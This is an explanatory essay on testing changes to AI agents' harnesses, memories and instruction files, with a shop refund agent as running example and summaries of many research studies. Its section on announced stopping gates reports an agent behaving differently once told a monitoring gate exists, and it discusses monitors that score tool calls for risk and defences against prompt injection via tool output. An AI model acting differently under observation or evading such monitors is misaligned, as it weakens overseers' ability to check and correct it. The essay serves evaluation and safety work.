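Suppose the old agent in the example had never refunded anyone. All 100 logged tickets would be explanations, 70 of them correct, each with a weight of 0.1. The formula would give 7% instead of 43%, and a million more tickets would still give about 7%. Owners usually edit an agent to make it do something it wasn't doing, so the actions missing from the log tend to be the ones they need to know about.

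This also limits what a system can learn from logs. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that chooses an agent's next operation, such as retrieving, checking, revising or submitting, while the language model stays fixed. The controller learned from a fixed set of scored runs, with more weight on those that beat the average for the same task. Yi and Song say it can amplify useful patterns in those runs but cannot directly learn strategies outside them. They added variety by collecting runs from exploratory harnesses as well as the original one. On 20 held-out retail tasks adapted from τ-bench, the learned controller raised the average score, measured with their own rubric, by 18.2 percentage points.

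The shop couldn't get the same benefit from its logs because it normally has one run per ticket, so each run is its own average and every run receives equal weight. A coding agent has more freedom because it can write a rule that no logged run followed, such as the refund rule. The log therefore has no results for the behaviour the rule introduces.

### Why long runs defeat the method

Each step gives the new agent another chance to depart from the log. If it repeats each logged action with probability 0.95, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of matching an entire 20-step run and an 8% chance of matching an entire 50-step run. The runs that do match are also the least informative, because the update made no difference to them.

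The weights also become unstable. If q/p is 1.2 at every step of one run and 0.8 at every step of another, their weights after 20 steps are 38 and 0.01. A few runs then determine the whole estimate. Liu and colleagues call importance weighting impractical for agents that take many turns, because the weights grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Researchers have proposed training a model of the environment on the logs and letting the new agent interact with that model. They report that this method ranks agents correctly on several benchmarks. But the model learns from the same logs, so if the old agent never called the refund tool, the model has no examples of how the tool responds.

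To measure how quickly two agents can diverge, Zhao and colleagues gave a new language model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged runs, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99, but only two after the researchers changed the low-level software that ran it. A harness edit such as adding one instruction is a smaller change than replacing the model, so it may leave more runs intact, but the software result shows that a small change can still disturb a run.

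### When a log is enough

Some changes don't require the agent to do anything new. Zhao and colleagues studied a stopping gate, which ends a run when a monitoring model gives the next tool call a risk score above a threshold. The shop might use a similar rule to hand a ticket to a person whenever the agent is about to refund more than $200.

A program replays the gate by recomputing its decision at every step of each old run. If the gate never fires, the run ends as logged. If it fires, the agent stops there, and the log already contains everything up to that point.

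Zhao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the logs are enough to determine the effect of such a gate. The owner must be able to recompute both the old and the new gate's decisions from the recorded inputs. Everything else must stay the same, including the model, the tools and the users, and the agent must not act differently because the gate exists. The owner must also declare how to count a stop, since the old logs don't show what a stop leads to. The shop, for instance, would have to decide whether a ticket it hands to a person counts as a failure.

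The log must also record when any harm occurred. In one example, the risk scores for four steps are 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a gate with a threshold of 0.94 stops the run at the third step. Stopping there would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only that the run caused harm, nobody can tell whether the gate would have helped.

The researchers tested an agent that ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. Replaying 1,000 logged runs predicted harm in 3.9% of runs with the stopping gate. The live rate was 3.0%, within the three-point margin the researchers had set in advance. From 300 other runs, they could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% if the log recorded harm at each step, but only 15.9% if the log lacked that timing.

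A small change to the gate, letting the agent try something else after a risky call is refused, removes this advantage because the old logs don't show what the agent would do next. From 7,200 logged runs, Zhao and colleagues could say only that harm would be between 24.4% and 34.5% under one such retry gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% under another. Both ranges include their limit of 25%, so they could not tell from the log whether either gate would meet it. The refund rule has the same problem, because the agent continues the conversation after paying.

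#### What happened when the agent knew about the gate

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran 400 matched sets of tasks with a stopping gate. The gate stopped 153 runs when the agent's prompt didn't mention it and 181 when the prompt announced it. Replay using logs from runs without the announcement matched the first result but underestimated the share of stopped runs in the second by about seven percentage points (95% interval, two to twelve). Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 runs in each condition. The experiment doesn't establish whether the agent was anticipating the gate or reacting to the prompt's wording in some other way.

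Many harness edits are announcements of this kind. The agent reads the refund rule at the start of every ticket, so the rule might change which records the agent opens or what it asks the customer well before a refund comes up. The shop can't assume that the old and new runs are the same up to the first refund.

### What the shop could replay

The shop can learn more by running the new agent on old situations. It can replay one decision, the rest of a run, or a whole conversation, and each relies on a different assumption:

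| Replay | What comes from the log | What runs again | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | Everything the agent had seen before one step | That step | The new agent would have reached the same point, and someone can judge the decision without seeing its consequences |
| Run from a saved state | Everything up to the restart | The rest of the run | The restored environment behaves as the original would have |
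| Conversation with a simulated user | The customer's request and the facts of the order | The whole conversation | The simulated user behaves like a customer |

#### A single decision

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model in repeated rounds and edits its own harness when the same mistakes recur. Before adopting an edit, the system replays two sets of logged decisions with their original inputs. The first set contains the failure the edit is meant to repair, and the second contains decisions that succeeded. By default, an edit must raise the share of acceptable decisions in the first set by at least ten percentage points and may lower it in the second by no more than two. The system can apply these thresholds because it has a fixed verifier for each decision.

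The shop has no such verifier, but it could replay the second step of 1,000 old tickets and list those on which the agent now calls the refund tool. Checking that list against the refund policy would take much less time than reading every ticket. The shop should also replay the step with the old instructions, because the model's output normally varies between runs. The later steps would still be untested, because by the third step the new agent has paid a refund, and the old logs contain no such situation.

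A similar method can test a repaired tool. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) feeds a recorded model output to the new version of a tool and actually runs it. In one incident, a refund tool used the order number to set the refund amount. Given the recorded request, the faulty tool repeats the mistake and the repaired one blocks it. The tests gave the correct result for all six incidents, but Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents along with the repairs and checks, and used a simulated model.

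Their system stops with an error if the new code calls a replayed component more or fewer times than the log records, which warns the developer that the recording no longer matches the code. It doesn't detect calls made in a different order if the counts stay the same. A test like this also doesn't show whether a changed agent would still make the recorded request.

#### A run from a saved state

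To find out what happens after the two runs part, someone has to continue the new run from that point. This requires a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment as it was at that step. Zhao and colleagues used snapshots to rerun only the cases that their retry gates had blocked:

| | Harm range from the log alone | Estimate with reruns | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry gate 1 | 24.4–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
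| Retry gate 2 | 10.0–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Their decision rule rejected the first gate and approved the second on both the reruns and the live results. With the log already collected, the reruns used about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. The saved states for the 7,200 runs took up 441 GB. In all four comparisons of this kind, live harm was higher than the estimate, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The checks on the restored environments compared only their files.

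One rerun is weak evidence about a decision, because the outcome is partly chance. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, return to a saved step in a question-answering agent's run and continue from it twice, once with the original action and once with an alternative. The same agent finishes both runs. They average the difference in final score over many such pairs to estimate how much the action was worth. They also have to restore details that the agent can't see, such as internal tool counters and the identity of the search index.

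Meng and colleagues save money by rerunning only a random sample of steps and weighting each by the inverse of its selection probability. Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of weighting, but here the researchers set the probabilities themselves, so they know them and can keep them above zero.

The shop would need copies of its order and payment systems from the time of each ticket, in a sandbox where a refund doesn't move real money. It would still have no way to put the customer back in the same situation and see how they would respond to the changed agent.

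#### A conversation with a simulated user

The shop could use a second language model to play the customer, giving it the original complaint and the facts of the order. The agent could then depart from the logged conversation and still get a reply, but the result would depend on how well the second model imitates a customer.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with real people, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people, volunteered more information at the start,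 and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong.

Some of these errors may cancel out when the shop compares two versions of its agent with the same simulated customers, but others won't. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated user who supplies a phone number before the agent asks for it. It also reports that the most common failure of simulated users hardly shows in the agent's score. If an update made the shop's agent stop asking for order numbers, a simulated customer who volunteered one would hide the regression.

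A simulator can also favour one agent over another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three suites of checks on simulated users that gave a selected agent more favourable feedback. None of the suites detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. A simulator could therefore pass all three and still lead the shop to approve an update because the simulated customers favoured the new version.

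## How does an edit made for one case change others?

The refund rule caused wrong refunds because the shop's agent reads it on every ticket, including those that differ from the original complaint. An edit can also affect other cases through stored lessons, shared code, and changes in how the agent interprets its other instructions.

### An instruction that every session loads

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI read a project's instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared four coding agents with and without such files. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to test more and explore more widely. As a result, the files consistently raised the cost and number of steps, but they did not significantly change the success rate.

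An instruction also stays in force after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a team tells its coding agent to report progress with Python's print function, later moves the whole project to a logging library, and forgets to delete the instruction. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects with conflicts like this one and had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

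Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu think the agents follow the file because the harness gives it to the model as an instruction and gives the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

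Adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But every session loads that sentence, and Xu and Wu tested it only where the file was out of date. If a team has just written down a new convention and hasn't converted its old code yet, the same sentence would probably make the agent keep using the old convention.

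An edit can also damage an instruction that other tasks depend on. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, three lines of instructions for answering reasoning questions. One line limited the length of the reasoning and required the last line to begin with "Answer:". The model then received one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and revised its instructions. Of the 27 usable revisions, 14 fixed the question that prompted them, but on average the revisions made 31% of the previously correct answers wrong.

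More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space, used a different answer format or left out the last line. Revisions that kept the line on length and format lost 4.9 points on average, and those that rewrote it lost 26, although the second group may also have changed more in other ways. Allowing longer answers and accepting other formats removed about half of the overall loss. In a second study, in which the model couldn't edit that line, its revisions broke only 5 to 7% of correct answers. A larger model might have left the line alone.

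### A lesson stored without its conditions

An agent can learn something true from one task and store it as if it were always true. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports this in a set of puzzle games without instructions. The agent works out the rules by acting, and it keeps its scripts and notes from one level of a game to the next.

In one game, the controls that move two markers together on level 4 are reversed on level 5, then reversed again on level 6. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the level-4 direction into level 5, where it was wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that no one could have found the mistake from the log of level 4, because the direction was correct on that level.

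The runs repaired it differently. One corrected the stored direction on level 5, carried the correction into level 6, found it wrong again and changed it back. The other two rewrote their scripts to make the direction a parameter, a value that someone has to supply each time the script runs. On level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The agent's written notes still listed the direction as a fact under each level and didn't mention that it needed checking on the next.

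The shop could make the same mistake if its agent learned from a ticket during a week of storms and noted that parcels to the islands take five days. A safer note would tell the agent to look up the courier's current estimate. But agents don't reliably find this kind of repair. In another game, a smaller model had a script with an adjustable step size and replaced it with fixed values on the next level. The games also gave quick feedback, whereas a customer who is told the wrong delivery time finds out days later and may never write back.

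### A memory that matches only on the surface

Some agents search their memory for entries that resemble the new task instead of loading every lesson. A lesson then affects fewer tasks, but they may be the wrong ones. At the shop, the agent could retrieve a note on how to cancel an order when a customer wants to stop a cancellation.

*STRATA* (2026) describes a case like this in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for simple science tasks. An agent called Hermes had to find a living thing, but its memory supplied a detailed procedure for an opposite goal that looked similar. Hermes followed the procedure word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research that likewise found that a memory can be relevant and have worked before without being useful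 now.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, looked for such failures in coding. They collected memories from several coding benchmarks and, for each new task, gave the agent the three closest memories from benchmarks other than the one under test. With GPT-5-mini, short general insights raised the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. But the agent also failed some tasks that it had solved without memory. Kim and colleagues sorted these failures into three categories, shown here with examples from the shop:

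| Category | What goes wrong | Possible example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-mismatched anchoring | A memory with only a superficial resemblance gives the agent false assumptions | A note about damaged items guides a ticket about a missing one |
| False validation confidence | A remembered check reassures the agent, which then overlooks the real requirements | The agent confirms that a refund went through but not that the customer was owed it |
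| Misapplied best-practice transfer | The agent repeats a habit that worked before, although the new task has different requirements | The agent asks for a photo of the damage when the parcel never arrived |

In one of their cases, the agent retrieved a memory about writing a new file in the programming language R. It applied the same pattern to a C++ project and overwrote the existing files without checking their structure. In another, the memory contained advice to check that the necessary data and model files existed before starting an expensive experiment. The agent cited this advice as a reason to do a short training run instead of a full one, and failed the task.

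The advice in the second case was sound, so the problem was how the agent used it. Retrieval may also be hard to improve. Kim and colleagues had a model pick the most helpful of 20 candidate memories, and separately had one rewrite the memories to fit the task, but both methods scored lower than a plain similarity search. They don't report how common each category was, and some of the failures may have happened by chance.

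Detailed records of past commands helped less than general insights. The records raised the average score by about one point but lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 31.5% to 27.0%. Kim and colleagues conclude that more abstract memories transfer better. But a memory can also be too abstract. The refund rule failed because it left out the details that determined who should get a refund.

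### Code that several tasks share

Suppose a customer complains that a refund was one cent short, and the coding agent changes the function that rounds prices. If invoices and discounts use the same function, their amounts change too.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software rather than an agent's harness. A coding agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, and its change passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later, the agent had to let users end a range of weekdays with Sunday. Eight of ten tests then failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to weekdays. When the agent started from the human developers' earlier patches instead of its own, it solved the task. The same kind of fault in a harness tool can go unnoticed until a task runs the affected code.

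Control code can do more damage because it can overrule decisions the agent would have made correctly. In one *Harness-R1* test, Gemini-3.5-Flash edited the harness of an agent that does chores in a simulated home. It had full evidence of the agent's failures and made a plausible diagnosis. It then wrote rules that ran before each action, estimated how far the task had progressed, and forced the action that seemed to fit. When a task involved two objects, the rules made the agent put the first one in place before it had collected both. Success on that batch of tasks fell from seven out of ten to zero.

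Limiting an edit to one function doesn't necessarily limit its effects. In He's second study, one agent wrote programs that used a shared library of helper functions. When the editor could change only the helper relevant to the failure, its edits broke 4.5 percentage points more of the correct answers than rewrites of the whole library did. The single-function edits still did better overall, by 6.8 points, because they repaired more answers.

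### Two edits that conflict

Instructions that accumulate from separate edits can contradict each other. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 16 cases in real projects, including a file that names two different directories for new components. *Arbiter* (2026) found contradictions in the instructions that ship with one version of Claude Code. One passage says to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, but the passage about saving code changes says "NEVER" to use it.

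Other conflicts are much harder to spot. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gave two models twelve written rules for writing small functions. One rule required functions to preserve the numeric type of their input, so a function for octagonal numbers should return 29.75 when given 3.5. Another required an error for any invalid input, including input of the wrong type.

With only the first rule, both models wrote a function that returned 29.75. With all twelve rules, both wrote a function that rejected the input 3.5, because they treated a decimal as the wrong type. Removing the invalid-input rule restored the correct result, while removing any one of the other ten made no difference. Mitsui then asked each model which existing rules conflicted with the type-preservation rule. In five attempts, neither model named the invalid-input rule, although running the function on 3.5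 exposed the conflict immediately.

The shop could create a similar conflict by letting customers identify an order with a gift code. If an older rule sends tickets with an invalid order number to a person, a ticket with a gift code would also go to a person if the model counts the code as an invalid order number.

Such damage was rare in Mitsui's experiments. Adding eleven unrelated rules overturned 3 of 51 decisions, and rules written to oppose those decisions also overturned only 3. But the functions were short and shared no code, so the experiments covered only some of the ways edits can conflict.

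Edits can interfere with each other even when they encourage the same behavior. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, new memory, new tools and new control code each improved a coding agent when added alone, and the three gains sum to 11.1 percentage points. The full harness, which also had new instructions, gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the new memory alone and 53.3% with the full harness. This is probably because several components prompted the agent to re-check its work, so it used its limited turns on repeated checks.

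### What happened to edits proposed after 30 coding sessions

*How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) tested individual edits on tasks other than the ones that prompted them. The edits came from /retro, a reusable set of instructions that tells a coding agent to review a finished session and propose changes to its harness. A person then decides which changes to adopt. This resembles learning from logs and user feedback, except that the evidence comes only from the session and includes no user complaint.

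Claude Code, using Claude Opus 5.5, worked on 30 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and ran /retro after each. Of its 125 proposals, 101 responded to something that had happened in the session, five had only a weak connection to the session, and 19 did not respond to anything in it. Eighteen of those 19 recommended lint checks, which scan code for style problems and likely mistakes. Many of these lint proposals were probably made because the /retro instructions treat a lack of automatic checks as a finding in itself.

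Treude and Baltes selected 24 proposals, which Claude Code implemented. Eleven of these produced changes that could be tested on another issue, and the researchers wrote a twelfth themselves from a further proposal. They tested the 12 changes in 13 comparisons, which they call transfer events. For each comparison, they chose another issue from the same repository and confirmed that the problem behind the change could occur there. They then ran five fresh sessions with the change and five without it.

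Six of the comparisons revealed little. In five, at most one of the sessions without the change ran into the problem, and in the sixth, no session used the change that the researchers had written. The other seven show how often Claude Code repeated the action that each change should have prevented:

| Repository | Change | Sessions without the change | Sessions with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
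| SymPy | Instruction naming the correct test command | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy | List of three tests known to fail | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy | Repair for an outdated data file, plus a comparison script | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx | List of known failures, with AGENTS.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx | List of known failures, with CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SymPy | List of known failures in two packages, plus a script | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
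| pytest | List of three tests known to fail | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Two changes eliminated the action, one reduced it and four didn't reduce it. Most of the changes were lists of tests that failed before Claude Code changed the code. Without a list, Claude Code often ran the tests on the unmodified code to check whether its edits had caused a failure. In the four comparisons with no reduction, the sessions ran into failures that weren't on the list. A repository's test command applies to every issue, but each list recorded only the failures that one session happened to find.

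The partial success is hard to interpret. The outdated data file behind that change caused no failures in the ten sessions, so the repair can't explain why the action became less common.

#### A list that caused the check it should have prevented

Treude and Baltes also ran three of the changes on control cases, which were unrelated issues from the same repositories. One Sphinx list named two failing tests and included an instruction to treat any other failure as a result of Claude Code's own edits. But the list was incomplete, so Claude Code had reason to suspect its own edits when it encountered an old failure that wasn't listed.

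On the control issue, four of five sessions with this list re-ran tests on the unmodified code, while none of the five without it did. The median session time rose from 82 to 245 seconds. The other Sphinx list had the same effect in one of five sessions on that issue, and the Astropy list had no such effect on its own control issue.

#### A second instruction in the same edit

The SymPy change that named the test command had a side effect. In the session that prompted it, Claude Code had tried pytest, which wasn't installed, before finding the project's own test command. The proposal's heading was "No pointer to the test runner", but the file it produced had a second line with an instruction to run the project's lint checks before finishing.

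The proposal's first line worked in all five sessions. The agent also followed the second line in all five, and the median session time rose from 88 to 156 seconds. Someone who approved the proposal after reading only its heading could easily have missed the second line, which made the sessions longer.

Sessions didn't start failing because of either side effect, so neither was a regression. In every comparison, the number of successful sessions with and without the change differed by at most one. In four of the seven informative comparisons, sessions were 5 to 28 seconds shorter with the change. An owner who tracked only task success would have missed both the time saved and the time lost.

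Each group had only five sessions, so these results can show that such side effects happen but not how common they are. Treude and Baltes chose issues where the original problem could occur, so the changes would probably help less often on ordinary tasks. They also tested only one agent, and the changes they could evaluate mainly concerned test commands and tests that were already failing.

### Why the coding agent cannot see these effects

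A coding agent that starts from a complaint usually has one log to work from, and the rule it proposes gives the right result in that log. In the late-parcel case, the customer was owed a refund, and "refund any order that arrives late" would have given her one. So would "refund late orders unless the customer gave a wrong address" or "refund late orders if the customer hasn't accepted a replacement". The log can't show which rule is right because all three give the same result in her case.

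Before writing the rule, the coding agent could search the shop's other logs for earlier tickets about late parcels, and it might find the customer who had typed the wrong house number. The agent would still need to know that refusing a refund was correct in that case. Old logs are less useful for the other mechanisms because they can't show how the model will interpret a new instruction alongside eleven others, or which future tasks will retrieve a new memory.

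The coding agent can also misread the log. In part of He's first experiment, the instructions contained a planted rule to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". In six of 12 such cases, the model concluded that it had failed to follow the rule, although following it had caused the error. None of the 12 revisions removed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. An AI assistant classified these explanations, so the counts are rough.

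Even with more evidence, an editor can fail to predict which cases its edit will break. The editor in *Agentic Harness Engineering* had logs and scores from 89 tasks. It predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the regressions, compared with 10.6% and 5.4% for random guesses. Some of the regressions were probably random variation between runs, which no editor could have predicted. Even so, if the shop's coding agent did equally well and the shop re-ran only the cases the agent flagged, the shop would miss about eight regressions in nine.

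## What happens when updates accumulate?

Suppose the shop keeps its refund rule. A month later the owner sees that refunds have risen sharply, and the coding agent adds a second rule, "ask for a photo before any refund". Customers whose parcels never arrived complain because they have nothing to photograph, so the coding agent adds an exception for missing parcels. All three edits respond to real problems, but earlier edits caused the last two. The logs used for the later edits also come from an agent that was already following the earlier ones.

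A series like this is harder to judge than a single update. The shop can't test the photo rule on its own, because it may have no purpose without the refund rule. With ten rules, 45 pairs might interact.

Small drops in performance also add up. A week's tickets are too few to reveal a one-point drop in the success rate, but ten updates that each lowered the rate by one point would lower it by ten. The shop might never notice the decline if it only compared each version with the one before.

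### The order in which tasks arrive

An agent that learns from its tasks can end up with a different memory if the same tasks arrive in a different order. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of task order on a memory system that groups logs by workflow and writes a short description of each group's shared procedure. The tasks came from ten environments, including a simulated home, web search and customer service. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent's average score was 44.1 when similar tasks arrived together and 39.6 when the order was random. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3.

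The shop's tickets arrive in whatever order customers send them, which is closer to the random condition. Qiu and colleagues recovered about half of the loss by holding back new logs until they had five of the same kind, then adding those to memory together.

With AutoSkill, an older system that extracts skills from past runs, later learning lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 6 to 9%, depending on the model. With LifeMem, it raised them by 3 to 7%, so later learning doesn't have to hurt performance on earlier tasks.

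### A memory built from correct solutions

A memory can become harmful even if every experience behind it is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn logs into general written lessons and revise those lessons as more logs arrive, a process the researchers call consolidation.

Their main experiments used coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. To solve a puzzle, the agent writes a program that turns each input grid into the correct output. The researchers built the puzzles from six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", and seven operations, such as recolouring the selected objects. They could therefore check whether a lesson combined puzzles that didn't belong together. The agent received a correct solution at every update, so incorrect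 evidence couldn't explain flaws in its memory.

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. When it then consolidated all 19 solutions into memory at once, it still solved at least 18 of the puzzles. When it instead updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round, even though it had seen every solution ten times by then.

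The difference was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Agents with a one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and those with a streamed memory 55.8%. GPT-5.4 probably solved some of the 19 puzzles by luck when it first scored 100%, so the fall from that score overstates the damage.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times:

| Memory | Average success rate | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
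|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds of updates | 38.5% | 20 |

The test used only puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of the runs, which favours the no-memory result in the first row. But this selection can't explain why more updates from the same correct solutions lowered the score from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the agent had a memory in both cases.

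For example, after ten rounds on the 19 puzzles, one of the memories contained only an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The agent then had to solve a new puzzle by erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 passed all ten test grids without memory, but when given this memory it applied the frame procedure and passed none.

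### Stronger models also rose and fell

Zhang and colleagues then gave four models full control of their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete entries as they liked. The researchers tested them on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 updates:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
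| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without memory. GLM 5.2 was back to its no-memory level, and the other two models were below theirs.

Some of this decline may be chance. The best score is the highest of several checkpoints, so a lucky checkpoint can look like a peak. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting score. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 11 fewer of the 50 puzzles at their last checkpoint than at their best, which is harder to explain by chance.

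Scores peaked after 32 to 128 updates. A team that tested Claude Sonnet 5 or GLM 5.2 after 64 updates would have correctly concluded that memory was helping, but by update 400, GLM 5.2 had lost the whole benefit.

The pattern also appeared outside the puzzles. On WebShop, the simulated store, one memory system raised an agent's success rate to 64% after learning from eight examples. With 128 examples, the rate was 20%, the same as without memory. In a wider comparison, each of seven published memory systems declined from its peak in at least one setting, though not in all of them.

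Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points.

### How the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms. The first is misgrouping, in which the agent writes one lesson from experiences that don't belong together. GPT-5.4 often did this when it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles. When it was free to keep individual examples, it eventually stored some of each of the six kinds of puzzle, which shows it could tell them apart. But this took 71 updates, and an agent that must write a lesson at every update has to group its experiences sooner than that. The shop's agent might similarly combine late parcels and missing parcels into one note about delivery problems.

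Repeated rewriting can also remove the conditions that limit a lesson's use, though the refund rule had none to begin with. In a simulated home, the small model GPT-5-nano repeatedly rewrote a memory that began as ten useful notes. After 20 updates the memory held 42 distinct notes, including advice that the agent could cool an object at the fridge without first putting it inside. By update 200 that advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 notes began with an instruction to light the target with a desk lamp at all times, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed a lamp.

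An agent running on the largest of three Qwen3.5 models completed 41 of those tasks with the original ten notes, 22 with the memory from update 200, and 19 with no memory. In a similar run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes into one in a single update, and each of the three models completed 6 to 13 fewer tasks as a result. A stronger model might have rewritten the notes more carefully.

The third mechanism is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When the researchers kept giving the agent one kind of puzzle, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A postal strike could cause the same problem at the shop by filling two weeks with nearly identical tickets, and complaints are also a narrow stream.

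These experiments mostly used successful examples, but real logs also contain failures. In one run of 200 puzzles, GPT-5.4 also saw its failed attempts and the wrong outputs they had produced. The researchers expected it to use these to remove bad lessons, but it mistook a recurring fragment of faulty code for a deliberate technique and wrote a lesson about shifting the strokes of "glyphs". No puzzle in the set used this rule, but two of the five lessons left at the end described it.

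### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new tasks. The training changes weights that old tasks may also depend on. Qiu and colleagues use the term for memory systems too, but Zhang and colleagues argue that what they observed is a different problem.

In the experiments, the model's weights never changed, so the agent could still solve the puzzles once the memory was gone. The decline also occurred without any new tasks, while the agent was repeatedly reading the solutions to the puzzles it was getting worse at.

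Mixing old examples with new ones during training, the usual remedy for catastrophic forgetting, would not have helped either. In the simulated home, mixing different kinds of task in one update made the memory worse, because the model merged lessons that should have stayed separate.

The faulty memories were missing old instructions and also contained false ones, such as the frame procedure. An agent may work out a forgotten procedure again, but it may never try if its memory contains a wrong one stated with confidence.

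### Keeping the logs themselves

If rewriting loses information, an agent could keep the original logs and read those instead. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of updating GPT-5.4's memory on the puzzle stream, with one new example per update. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

| What the agent could do at each update | Success rate after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
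| Add lessons while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The solved examples were the most useful memory. Even the agent that wrote each lesson from scratch did slightly worse, which suggests that a model loses some information the first time it summarizes an example.

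Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding rewriting raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points, which is about the typical variation between runs with rewriting allowed. Also hiding the earlier lessons added another 20 points, but hiding them didn't help when each update covered eight examples instead of one. The evidence that frequent consolidation does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much each step contributes.

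Individual records also did well on more realistic tasks. In the simulated home, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded at 91% of tasks when its prompt contained a summary of each past run. It succeeded at 57 to 75% with three systems that write general lessons, and at 52% without memory. But on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone and web apps, lesson-writing systems sometimes did better.

When the puzzle agent could choose between keeping examples and writing lessons, it mostly kept examples. An agent that could only keep or delete examples did at least as well. But a store of logs keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to condense it. They found that waiting for 32 examples before each update reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

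The shop also doesn't know which of its logs show a success, whereas the puzzle experiment kept only correct solutions as examples. If the shop kept the logs of its 40 wrong refunds as examples, the agent would probably copy those mistakes.

### Lessons with a link to their source

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that keeps both the lessons and the logs they came from. Each lesson links to the full log of the original run and to an explanation of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts each task with all the lessons and is instructed to look up the source when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run.

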